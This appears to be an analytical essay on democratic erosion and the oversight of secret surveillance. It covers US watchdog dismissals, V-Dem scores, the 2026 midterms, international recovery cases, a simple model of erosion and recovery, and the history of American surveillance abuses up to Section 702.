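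Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of the vote on average. When the two candidates differed in party and policy about as much as real candidates do, the loss was only 3.5 percent. About 13 percent of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's candidate over democratic principles. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side.

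A penalty of 3.5 percent would defeat a candidate heading for 51 percent of the vote but not one heading for 55 percent, so it deters candidates in close races but has almost no effect on those in safe seats.

Choosing between invented candidates in a survey has no real consequences. Respondents also read each undemocratic position once, as one line among several, whereas a real scandal can fill the news for weeks. Graham and Svolik partly addressed these weaknesses by studying a real election. The night before a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast after the news broke. They found that some voters punished him, mainly in politically moderate areas, but he still won.

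It is also possible that voters care about democracy but disagree about who is violating it. Suthan Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, found that people tend to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it serves policies they like. That would make voters less cynical than Graham and Svolik's results suggest, but no more useful as a check. This is discouraging for surveillance, where the facts are much harder to establish than in a survey that stated each candidate's position outright.

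But elections are only one check. Senators stopped Roosevelt's court plan less than a year after voters had re-elected him by a huge margin. The study shows that a party's voters are unlikely to restrain a government alone, but it doesn't measure what judges, officials or party colleagues would do.

### Where privacy falls among rights

Some legal limits have better defenders than others. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared the constitutions of 186 countries with how their governments behaved. They found that countries whose constitutions protected rights people exercise through organisations, such as forming a union or a political party, tended to respect those rights more, but they found no such link for individual rights such as free expression.

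Their explanation is that a right to form unions helps create unions, which then have members, money and a strong interest in defending that right. An organisation also helps with Weingast's problem, because a worker who is unsure whether anyone else will strike can wait for the union to call a strike, and then has good reason to expect others to join.

Privacy looks much more like the individual rights. People whose messages the government reads may never find out, and they probably don't belong to an organization of others in the same position. Digital-rights groups do bring lawsuits and publicise abuses, but they defend a scattered public that can't easily tell them when something has gone wrong, whereas a union usually hears from a member who has lost a job.

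Some targets of surveillance are organisations with good lawyers. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the FBI's "sensitive" searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These searches involve political, media and religious groups, their prominent members, and similar subjects. They can be legitimate, for example when a foreign government is hacking a political party. But a newspaper can't learn from these totals whether it was one of the subjects, so it can't use its lawyers as it would if the police had raided its office.

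Chilton and Versteeg found a pattern across countries, which could have other explanations. For example, a country may write union rights into its constitution because its unions are already powerful. The researchers used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they couldn't rule it out because no one can assign constitutions at random. Their average also includes many dictatorships, and an individual right that does nothing where courts obey the government might still do a lot in a stable democracy with independent courts. The study gives reason to doubt that a privacy clause is enough on its own, and to build organisations that will defend it, but it doesn't show that the clause is useless.

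### The removal of American watchdogs since 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after his second inauguration, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could dismiss them again after 30 days' notice.

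The privacy board's members had weaker legal protection. The board grew out of the 9/11 Commission, the inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, which thought the government's new powers called for "an enhanced system of checks and balances" (quoted in U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The board needs a quorum of three members to conduct official business. Members serve six-year terms, but no law expressly stops the president from firing them (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025).

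On 21 January 2025 the White House personnel office gave Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten two days to resign from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both men in 2018, to seats held by Democrats. They refused to resign and were dismissed, as was the board's third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The only remaining member was a Republican, Beth Williams, so the board no longer had a quorum. LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deprive the board of its quorum.

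Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025. He reasoned that Congress must have meant to protect the members, because a president who could fire them at will would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. The three-judge panel thought the government would probably win, because the president can fire officials of this rank at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. If the panel is right, the board's independence depended on an institutional norm rather than a legal limit, and ended when a president ignored that norm.

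In October 2025 the appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). That case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator whose members the president could by law remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down this protection 6–3 and overruled the precedent that had supported such protections since 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other agencies at will too. The next day, the Court refused to review the firing of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After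 Slaughter Decision*).

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes him as saying that if the president can remove officials who use his power, they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". This is a serious argument when applied to a regulator that can fine companies, since voters have no other way to punish it for bad decisions. It is much weaker when applied to a watchdog that tells the public what the president's own agencies are doing, because voters can hold a president accountable only for what they know about.

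The privacy board might fall outside the ruling for a related reason. The majority tied its decision to executive powers such as making binding rules, deciding claims and suing in the government's name, while the board mainly reads files and writes reports. But LeBlanc would still have to overcome the appeals court's earlier point that the statute doesn't clearly protect him.

The case was still open in mid-November 2026. On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the board's members. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that four days later a panel of that court considered the removals of members from two little-known boards, very probably including the privacy board. Franklin did not sue, and the delay has already settled much of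 the dispute, because Felten could have served only until January 2026. If LeBlanc wins, he can serve until January 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum unless the president appoints someone else.

The board has continued to publish, and in April 2026 its staff issued the report on Section 702 that included the figures on sensitive searches. The staff found that the programme was highly valuable and that the 2024 reforms appeared to be working. They also worried that FBI employees might now be searching for Americans' information too rarely, partly because they feared being punished for mistakes. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called the result "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov, and Senator Ron Wyden told people not to fall for it.

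Williams has a reasonable defence. In a speech that Hendrix quotes in *Watching the Watchers*, she pointed out that one Republican had led the board alone in 2017 and 2018, and that two Democrats had been its only members in 2021 and 2022. The full board had approved the Section 702 project in December 2024, before the dismissals, and had also adopted the rules that let staff publish without a quorum. The staff disclosed the near-fourfold rise in sensitive searches, which a completely captured body might have left out. In 2025, the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had both reached similar conclusions about the reforms.

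The report may well be accurate, but the public has less reason to trust it. Earlier boards included members from both parties who could read the secret files and object publicly if they thought a conclusion was wrong. Now agreement means little, because the only member left is one the president chose not to remove. In Weingast's model, citizens can no longer learn much about *p* from the board's reassurance.

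Other checks besides the board have also weakened. A text in the Congressional Record (govinfo) accuses the administration of dismantling an FBI office that audited compliance with Section 702 and intimidating the Justice Department's inspector general into inaction, though the inspector general's office published a review of the FBI's searches in October 2025. *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the president left the federal Election Assistance Commission without leaders in July 2026, though its career staff could continue their daily work.

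Congress still has some ways to respond. The Congressional Research Service suggests, for example, that Congress could require a quorum before an agency acts. The Senate could then block a president from using a regulator by refusing to confirm new members. But a quorum rule also makes it easier for a president to disable an oversight body, as happened when the president removed enough members of the privacy board to break its quorum.

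Congress could also take back powers that it had granted on the understanding that independent officials would use or supervise them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, noted that this might require overriding a veto, which takes two thirds of both houses, because a president would be unlikely to give up the powers willingly. When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, the privacy board had a quorum to oversee it. The board lost its quorum nine months later, and in 2025 the FBI searched data collected under Section 702 for Americans' information 7,413 times.

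## How often do established democracies erode, and do they recover?

The removal of the American watchdogs would be less worrying if established democracies rarely declined, or soon recovered when they did. Researchers have to measure democracy to find out, and they disagree about how to do it.

### Scoring a democracy

V-Dem relies mainly on expert judgement. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute to its data, answering questions such as how likely a legislature is to investigate the executive for breaking the law. They typically answer on a scale from 0 to 4, and a statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for how harshly each expert grades. The results feed into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. One part of the index covers elections and the freedoms of speech and association that make them fair, and the other covers the courts, the legislature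 and the rule of law, which are supposed to restrain whoever wins.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how V-Dem distinguishes real declines from year-to-year noise in its scores. V-Dem looks for yearly falls of more than 0.01 in the electoral part of the index, and if these add up to more than 0.1 within several years, it classes the country as *autocratising*. A country that loses 0.03 a year for four years qualifies, but one that loses 0.05 and then stabilises doesn't. A dictatorship that becomes harsher can also autocratise, but the process is called democratic backsliding only when it starts in a democracy.

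V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. A *closed autocracy* does not hold multiparty elections for its executive. An *electoral autocracy* holds them, but they are not free and fair. An *electoral democracy* has free and fair elections. A *liberal democracy* also has effective checks on the executive and protects citizens equally under the law.

### The latest scores

V-Dem counted 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 becoming more democratic. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts becoming more autocratic is more likely to break down than to survive.

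The figure of 15 in 28, or 54 percent, describes the countries that are in decline now, not the chance that a democracy that has just started to slip will fail. Countries leave the list when their decline ends, whether they recover, as South Korea did, or settle into stable autocracy, as Türkiye did. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies also joined the list only in the past two years, so they have had little time to break down.

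The V-Dem Institute's democracy score for the United States fell by 24 percent in 2025, and the country's rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. That classification is less certain than the fall in score, because V-Dem marks the United States as a borderline case that could still be a liberal democracy.

Congress accounts for the largest part of the decline. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, its lowest level in over a century. V-Dem rounds this 29 percent loss up to a third. Experts' rating of oversight of the executive, on a 0-to-4 scale, dropped from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. Constraints from the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. In 1975, Senator Church used congressional oversight, the check that has now weakened most, to uncover what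 the NSA was doing.

V-Dem reassesses election quality only in years with a national election, so its 2025 scores for American elections repeat its 2024 judgement. The lack of change is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

Two other organisations also find a decline in American democracy. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, tracks 30 indicators of it. Its *Global Democracy Report* (2026) finds that nearly half, including judicial independence and press freedom, have fallen to their lowest level since its records began in 1975. The *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) from Freedom House, an American non-profit, records a much more gradual decline, from 93 points out of 100 in 2005 to 81 now. Freedom House also examined eight areas between July and mid-October 2026. It rated one stable and five under pressure, and gave its worst rating, "serious concern", to government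 accountability and the media.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

All three organisations depend heavily on people's judgement, which alarming news may influence. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng checked whether the worldwide decline also appeared in facts that need little interpretation. They looked at how often ruling parties lose elections and by how much, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

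Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic and started giving lower scores to countries that haven't changed. They can't rule out that leaders have learned to undermine democracy in ways that simple counts miss, but they argue that nobody has shown this.

In a reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers argue that the countable facts cover too little of what democracy means. For example, a government can win by a normal margin after taking over the television stations, and a count of jailed journalists leaves out those who have stopped writing about the government. The researchers also checked their own data for growing pessimism and found little evidence of it.

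International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) reports no change in 81 percent of all indicators across all countries. If experts had become more pessimistic everywhere, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. However, this is not independent support for V-Dem, because International IDEA takes many of its underlying scores from V-Dem's data. It also doesn't rule out a narrower bias against countries that are constantly in the news, which might well include the United States.

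Anyone can also check some of the evidence on the American case, including the dismissals of inspectors general and privacy board members. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters according to Nord and colleagues. These facts make it hard to believe that the decline exists only in the experts' judgment, but they don't show whether the right score is 0.57 or 0.67. Freedom House recorded a smaller fall, which is another reason to trust the direction of the change more than its size.

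Neither method is good at detecting the misuse of surveillance. Experts can't lower a country's score for a secret programme, and a count of election results would reveal one only if it had already helped the government win. A country could therefore score well on both kinds of measure during the early years of misuse.

### How rare is breakdown in rich, old democracies?

Most of the countries on V-Dem's list are poorer than the United States or became democratic more recently, and both differences matter. Daniel Treisman's *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) compared recent backsliding with the historical record. It found that the current rate had precedents, and that the characteristics of today's democracies, many of them fairly poor, explain it well. Based on the historical pattern, Treisman estimated that the probability of a breakdown in the United States was extremely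 low.

*Why Democracies Survive* (2022), by Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, similarly found that democracies often backslide without breaking down into authoritarian rule. Rich democracies and old ones were particularly likely to survive.

This record is the best evidence for relying on stable institutions, and it should make anyone hesitate before predicting an American dictatorship. But even a perfect record is compatible with a substantial risk over several decades. Suppose that 20 rich, old democracies have each gone 50 years without a breakdown, for a total of 1,000 country-years. If the true risk were 0.3 percent a year, the chance of a perfect record would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The record is therefore good evidence that the annual risk is no higher than about 0.3 percent. But a risk of 0.3 percent a year adds up to 14 percent over the next 50 years.

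Treisman, Brownlee and Miao also measured democratic breakdown, which is more extreme than misuse. A government can use its files to ruin an opposition candidate and still hold elections that count as free, so misuse should be more common than breakdown. Their data come almost entirely from a time when governments needed many people to watch and coerce citizens. If AI changes that, a democracy's wealth and age may protect it less than they used to.

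### What the 2026 midterms corrected

The American congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of whether voters could still check the administration. The V-Dem Institute had called them critical. The government did not invite foreign observers, which made the elections harder to assess. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, regretted the decision. The organisation had observed 12 American federal elections since 2002 and had always been invited before.

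The president's party lost heavily. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reports the largest House majority since 1992, and Democrats also took the Senate. A government that loses this badly probably hasn't rigged the vote, whether or not observers were present.

Republicans had redrawn electoral maps in several states to protect their majority, but in places the plan backfired. To win more districts, a party has to spread its voters more thinly. If it arranges to win 11 districts with 53 percent each, it can lose all 11 to a four-point swing. In North Carolina, Republicans had aimed to win 11 of the 14 seats, but Democrats were on course to win 10 when the political scientist Frances Lee discussed the results in an interview, *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026). In September, Lee had predicted a normal midterm,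 and she now thought she had been too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in over a century, and Republican losses were almost exactly what you would expect from past elections under such an unpopular president.

Lee also pointed to what political scientists call *loser's consent*, the willingness of defeated politicians to accept that the winner may govern. Trump flagrantly broke this institutional norm after losing in 2020. In 2026 he accepted the results and congratulated the Democrats. Losing candidates had also conceded by the time Lee spoke, though some of the closest races were still undecided. This is encouraging evidence that a norm can recover after powerful people break it, but a president gives up much less by accepting the loss of Congress than by accepting the loss of the presidency.

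Observers disagree about how much the midterm results will protect American democracy. McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, argues that the Democratic victories ensure that any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions in the next two years will fail. Grossman (2026), in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*, welcomes the results but expects the backsliding to get worse. Okafor (2026), in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy*, also considers American democracy "in the red".

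McFaul's confidence goes too far when applied to surveillance, because the election has improved the chance that someone will discover misuse more than the chance that Congress can stop it. From January 2027, the new majorities can call witnesses, demand documents, withhold money and reject appointments, and CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) predicts a clash with the administration over oversight. This could repair much of the damage that V-Dem recorded in Congress. But the president still commands the agencies until January 2029. To pass a new legal limit over his veto, Congress would need 290 votes in the House, about 30 more than the Democrats have, and two thirds of the Senate.

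### Do recoveries last?

Winning one election is at most the start of a recovery. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), an earlier study led by Marina Nord, identified 102 *U-turns* since 1900, in which a country began to democratise again within about five years of its decline. About half of all episodes of autocratisation became U-turns, and in the past 30 years the share was 73 percent. Nine in ten U-turns returned the country to its earlier level of democracy or above it.

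These figures are encouraging, but Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that they overstate the countries' resilience. The three researchers followed countries after their recoveries and found that many soon started to decline again. They don't consider a country resilient if it repeatedly declines and recovers.

Both findings can be true, because Nord's team asked whether countries returned to their earlier level of democracy and the critics asked whether they stayed there. The latest V-Dem data give the critics some support. Zambia restored electoral democracy in 2022 but had slipped to a borderline autocracy by 2025. Ecuador and Tunisia left the list of U-turns in 2025, and both now seem to be becoming less democratic again, though Tunisia's U-turn had been little more than a return of elections designed to legitimise its ruler.

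The United States fits the same pattern. Its V-Dem score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term. By 2023 it had regained only half of that loss, reaching 0.79, and it then fell to 0.57. Many Americans had thought in 2021 that their institutions had passed the test.

**Poland** shows why removing a government is easier than undoing its work. The Law and Justice party governed for eight years from 2015 and filled the courts with judges whose appointments many Polish and European jurists considered unlawful. It lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition began restoring the courts and public media. Poland's score on V-Dem's index has risen by 0.228 since 2022 but was still below its 2015 level at the end of 2025. Tusk's government can't dismiss the disputed judges without doing what it accused its predecessor of doing, and it needs the president's signature to change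 the law. In 2025 Poles elected a president backed by Law and Justice, Karol Nawrocki, and the coalition doesn't have enough votes to override his vetoes.

**Brazil's** test was shorter and more violent. Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 presidential election, and in January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The army did not join them. The courts later barred Bolsonaro from office and convicted him of attempting a coup, and he began serving his sentence in November 2025. Brazil's score has risen by 0.164 since 2022, but it predates the October 2026 presidential election, and three years of improvement are too few to rebut Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr.

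In **South Korea**, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, members climbed over the fence to get in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Assembly impeached him, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and voters elected the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, in June. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. V-Dem classes South Korea as a liberal democracy and considers it close to a full recovery from its democratic decline.

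This is probably the best recent example of norms and legal limits working together, but the outcome also depended on people who could refuse. A deputy head of the intelligence service testified that the chief of military counterintelligence had asked him that night to help locate the politicians on a list, and that he had not helped. With an AI surveillance system, the counterintelligence chief might not have needed his help. If soldiers had known where every legislator was, they might have stopped enough of them on the road to prevent the vote.

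In **Hungary**, a change of government took much longer. Viktor Orbán's government had rewritten the constitution and the electoral rules, and V-Dem had classed the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Voters still removed it in April 2026, after 16 years, giving Péter Magyar's Tisza party more than two thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded. His defeat is strong evidence that even a deeply entrenched government can lose an election. Unlike Tusk, Magyar has the votes to change the constitution, but he could also use them to entrench himself. V-Dem's current scores end in 2025, so they don't yet reflect the change of government, and it is too early to call it a recovery.

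Mauritius is a less famous case but more relevant to surveillance. It was one of Africa's most enduring democracies until its government began censoring the media and harassing journalists, and V-Dem downgraded it to a borderline autocracy in 2023. The government was also tapping telephones, and the public found out. Despite this conventional surveillance, voters removed the government in 2024. By 2025 the country was an electoral democracy again, with the largest improvement of the ten U-turns now under way.

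In all these countries, opponents of the government could still organise, journalists could still publish, or enough officials still declined to help. Governments that want to stay in power target these same sources of resistance. Nord and colleagues find media censorship growing in 32 of the 44 autocratising countries and repression of civil society in 30, up from 22 of 45 in their count a year earlier. A powerful AI system would make both censorship and repression easier, so it might prolong a period of democratic erosion even if it did not cause it.

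### How slower recovery changes the odds

If a government willing to misuse an AI surveillance system had a 1 percent chance of coming to power each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of this happening at least once would be 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a century.

Those figures don't include recovery. Suppose that a country is always in one of two states, good or bad. Each year a good country turns bad with probability *e* (for erosion), and a bad one recovers with probability *r*. Let *x* be the share of time it spends in the bad state over the long run. For that share to hold steady, movement into the bad state has to equal movement out of it:

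(1 − *x*) × *e* = *x* × *r*, so *x* = *e* / (*e* + *r*)

If a bad country has a 1 in 8 chance of recovering each year, its bad periods last eight years on average, which is how long Law and Justice governed Poland. With a 1 percent chance each year that a good country turns bad, the long-run share of bad countries is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.125), or 7 percent. If the surveillance system helps bad governments stay in power and cuts the chance of recovery to 1 percent a year, the share rises to 50 percent, even though bad governments come to power no more often.

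All these inputs are illustrative, and 1 in 8 may be too high. Law and Justice, Bolsonaro and Orbán together governed for 28 years before voters removed them, or about one removal every nine years. But counting only governments that lost overstates how often voters remove them. Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Türkiye had governed for about 35 years between them by the end of 2025, and neither had lost power. Including their time lowers the rate to three removals in 63 years, or 1 in 21. Five hand-picked governments can't give a reliable estimate, but they show the likely direction of the error.

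The table shows how the long-run share changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of turning bad | Yearly chance of recovery | Share of time in the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 1 in 8 | 7% |
| Slower recovery, as in the five governments | 1% | 1 in 21 | 17% |
| Recovery does not last | 10% | 1 in 8 | 44% |
| The system entrenches bad governments | 1% | 1% | 50% |

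The third row is a crude version of the warning from Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr. If a country that has backslid once remains ten times as likely to do so again, its recoveries don't last long, even when they come quickly.

The chance of being in the bad state can take a very long time to reach its long-run value. Under the last row's odds, a country that starts in the good state has a 32 percent chance of being in the bad state after 50 years, and still only a 43 percent chance after a century. In the starting case, the chance nearly reaches its limit of 7 percent within a few decades.

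The model ignores that real countries have more than two states, that their risks change over time, and that some bad governments do far more harm than others. More importantly, nobody has measured how much an AI surveillance system would slow recovery in a former democracy. The Chinese evidence suggests that facial recognition suppresses protest, but protest is only one route to recovery, and Orbán lost power in an election. Cutting the chance of recovery from 1 in 8 to 1 in 100 may be far too pessimistic for cameras and text analysis alone. It is more plausible if the government also has police or soldiers that cannot refuse an order.

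Even so, the formula helps in judging the claim that good norms can compensate for a dangerous system. Only the ratio of *e* to *r* affects the long-run share. If the system makes recovery 12.5 times less likely, as in the last row, norms would have to reduce the yearly chance of a bad government taking power by the same factor, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,250, to return the share to 7 percent.

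## What has the United States done with its secret surveillance powers?

Democracy scores can miss secret abuses, so a country's own record is a better guide to how well it controls its intelligence agencies. Several times in the United States, an agency has abused its powers, someone has exposed the abuse, and Congress or the courts have changed the rules.

### COINTELPRO, Shamrock and Minaret

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a set of secret programmes called COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program") against groups that its director, J. Edgar Hoover, considered subversive. It first targeted the Communist Party, then the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. The Church Committee later found that the FBI had carried out 2,370 actions. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. In 1969 the bureau sent a Chicago gang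 leader a false warning that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. In an overlapping campaign, it mailed Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

Much of this was misuse in the strict sense, because the FBI was punishing lawful dissent. Antiwar activists, rather than an oversight body, uncovered it. In March 1971 they broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and mailed copies to newspapers. Hoover shut COINTELPRO down the next month. One stolen page had the programme's name on it, and Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, had to sue the government to find out what the name meant.

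The NSA had two programmes of its own. Under **Shamrock**, which began in 1945, before the agency existed, three telegraph companies handed over copies of international telegrams without a warrant. In its last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The defence secretary ended the programme in May 1975, after the Church Committee began asking questions. **Minaret** was the watch list discussed at the 1975 Senate hearings. Between 1967 and 1973, the NSA searched intercepted messages for about 1,650 American names supplied by other agencies. The public learned only in 2013, from a declassified NSA history, that the list had included King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Church.

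The NSA's Minaret watch list ended before the public knew about it. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a bombing case, that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups in the name of national security. The next year Attorney General Elliot Richardson realised that the list might be illegal under that ruling and told the NSA to stop sending him its results. A legal limit can therefore work inside a secret programme if an official is willing to apply it, though by then the list had run for six years.

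Hardly anyone was punished for these abuses. The Justice Department considered prosecuting people over the NSA's programmes but decided against it. In 1980 a jury convicted two senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorising illegal break-ins during a hunt for left-wing bombers. They were fined $5,000 and $3,500, and President Reagan pardoned them a few months later.

The reforms were more substantial. The attorney general wrote guidelines that restricted FBI investigations of political groups, and both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to convince a judge that the person it wanted to wiretap was probably an agent of a foreign power. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) traced the law directly to the earlier spying on civil rights activists, antiwar protesters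 and political opponents.

### The warrantless programme of 2001

As far as anyone knows, the government complied with FISA for 23 years. In October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without seeking warrants from the FISA court. The agency also began collecting *metadata* in bulk, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Government lawyers argued that the president's powers as commander-in-chief overrode the statute.

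The president renewed the programme every few weeks, and each renewal carried the attorney general's signature. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to sign. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the office that advises the government on the law, had concluded that the programme's bulk collection of internet metadata had no legal basis. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was in charge. On 10 March two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he backed Comey.

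Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith, FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials then prepared to resign. It was an election year, and mass resignations would have been hard to explain without revealing the programme. Bush gave way, and within weeks the NSA stopped the disputed collection.

This may be the best American example of officials enforcing a legal limit in secret against a president's wishes. They succeeded because the programme needed their cooperation and they were prepared to lose their jobs. But in July 2004, less than four months after the bulk collection stopped, the surveillance court allowed the NSA to restart it under a different reading of the law. The officials had objected to the legal basis, and they dropped their objection once the government found a better one.

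*The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping to the public in December 2005, more than four years after it began. The paper had held the story for about a year at the government's request. Its sources said the NSA was monitoring up to 500 people inside the United States at any one time.

Congress responded by legalising much of what the NSA had been doing. In 2008 it passed Section 702, which let the agency target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and it protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. No official was prosecuted for the programme, but prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, under the Espionage Act after he talked to a reporter. Drake had complained internally about waste and privacy, and preferred a rival design called ThinThread. In 2011 prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act charges, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

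### Snowden's disclosures and the 2015 reform

The bulk collection of telephone records continued, and from 2006 the surveillance court approved it on the condition that analysts search the records only for numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the protections had "never functioned effectively". He restricted the programme for several months and then let it resume. The public did not learn about his ruling until September 2013.

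By then Edward Snowden had leaked the court order that made Verizon, a telephone company, hand over its customers' call records every day. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that the NSA was building a database of call records, but the government had never confirmed it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the intelligence director, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer from secret briefings but could not correct him without revealing secrets. Clapper kept his job, while Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia.

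The reform that followed took away the NSA's ability to collect telephone records in bulk. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection was illegal, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and made the NSA request them for particular suspects. The agency still received records it was not entitled to have. In 2018 it deleted everything it had gathered since 2015, and it shut the programme down soon afterwards. Congress let the legal authority expire in 2020.

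The 2015 law also required the government to publish the surveillance court's important opinions, as far as secrecy allowed. It left Section 702 alone, though Snowden's documents had shown how the NSA used it to obtain data from companies such as Google and Facebook.

### How Section 702 works

Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, ask the surveillance court to approve *certifications*. Each certification describes a type of intelligence the government wants, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. The court also reviews the rules for choosing targets, keeping data and searching it. If it approves, the agencies can pick individual targets without going back to a judge.

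The NSA or FBI selects a foreign target's email address or telephone number, and American companies have to hand over the communications. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). In 2024 Congress expanded the permitted purposes by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court rejected the first certification for drug trafficking in February 2025 because it wanted stricter protection for Americans' information, then approved an amended one in April.

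When the government searches the stored data for a particular American, critics call it a *backdoor search*, because the government would have needed a warrant to collect that person's messages directly. Supporters reply that the government already holds the data lawfully and is only looking through it.

The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, which in 2025 were about 3 percent of targets, or roughly 10,600. Its searches still cause the most concern, because the FBI investigates people inside the United States and can have them arrested.

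### Improper searches and the fall in the numbers

FBI staff often broke the rules for searching Section 702 data. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, reports more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard between 2020 and early 2022, and quotes the surveillance court's description of "persistent and widespread violations". According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), FBI staff searched without good reason for the names of people including protesters of the left and right, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors thought that a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found enough evidence of foreign links for only eight of the search terms.

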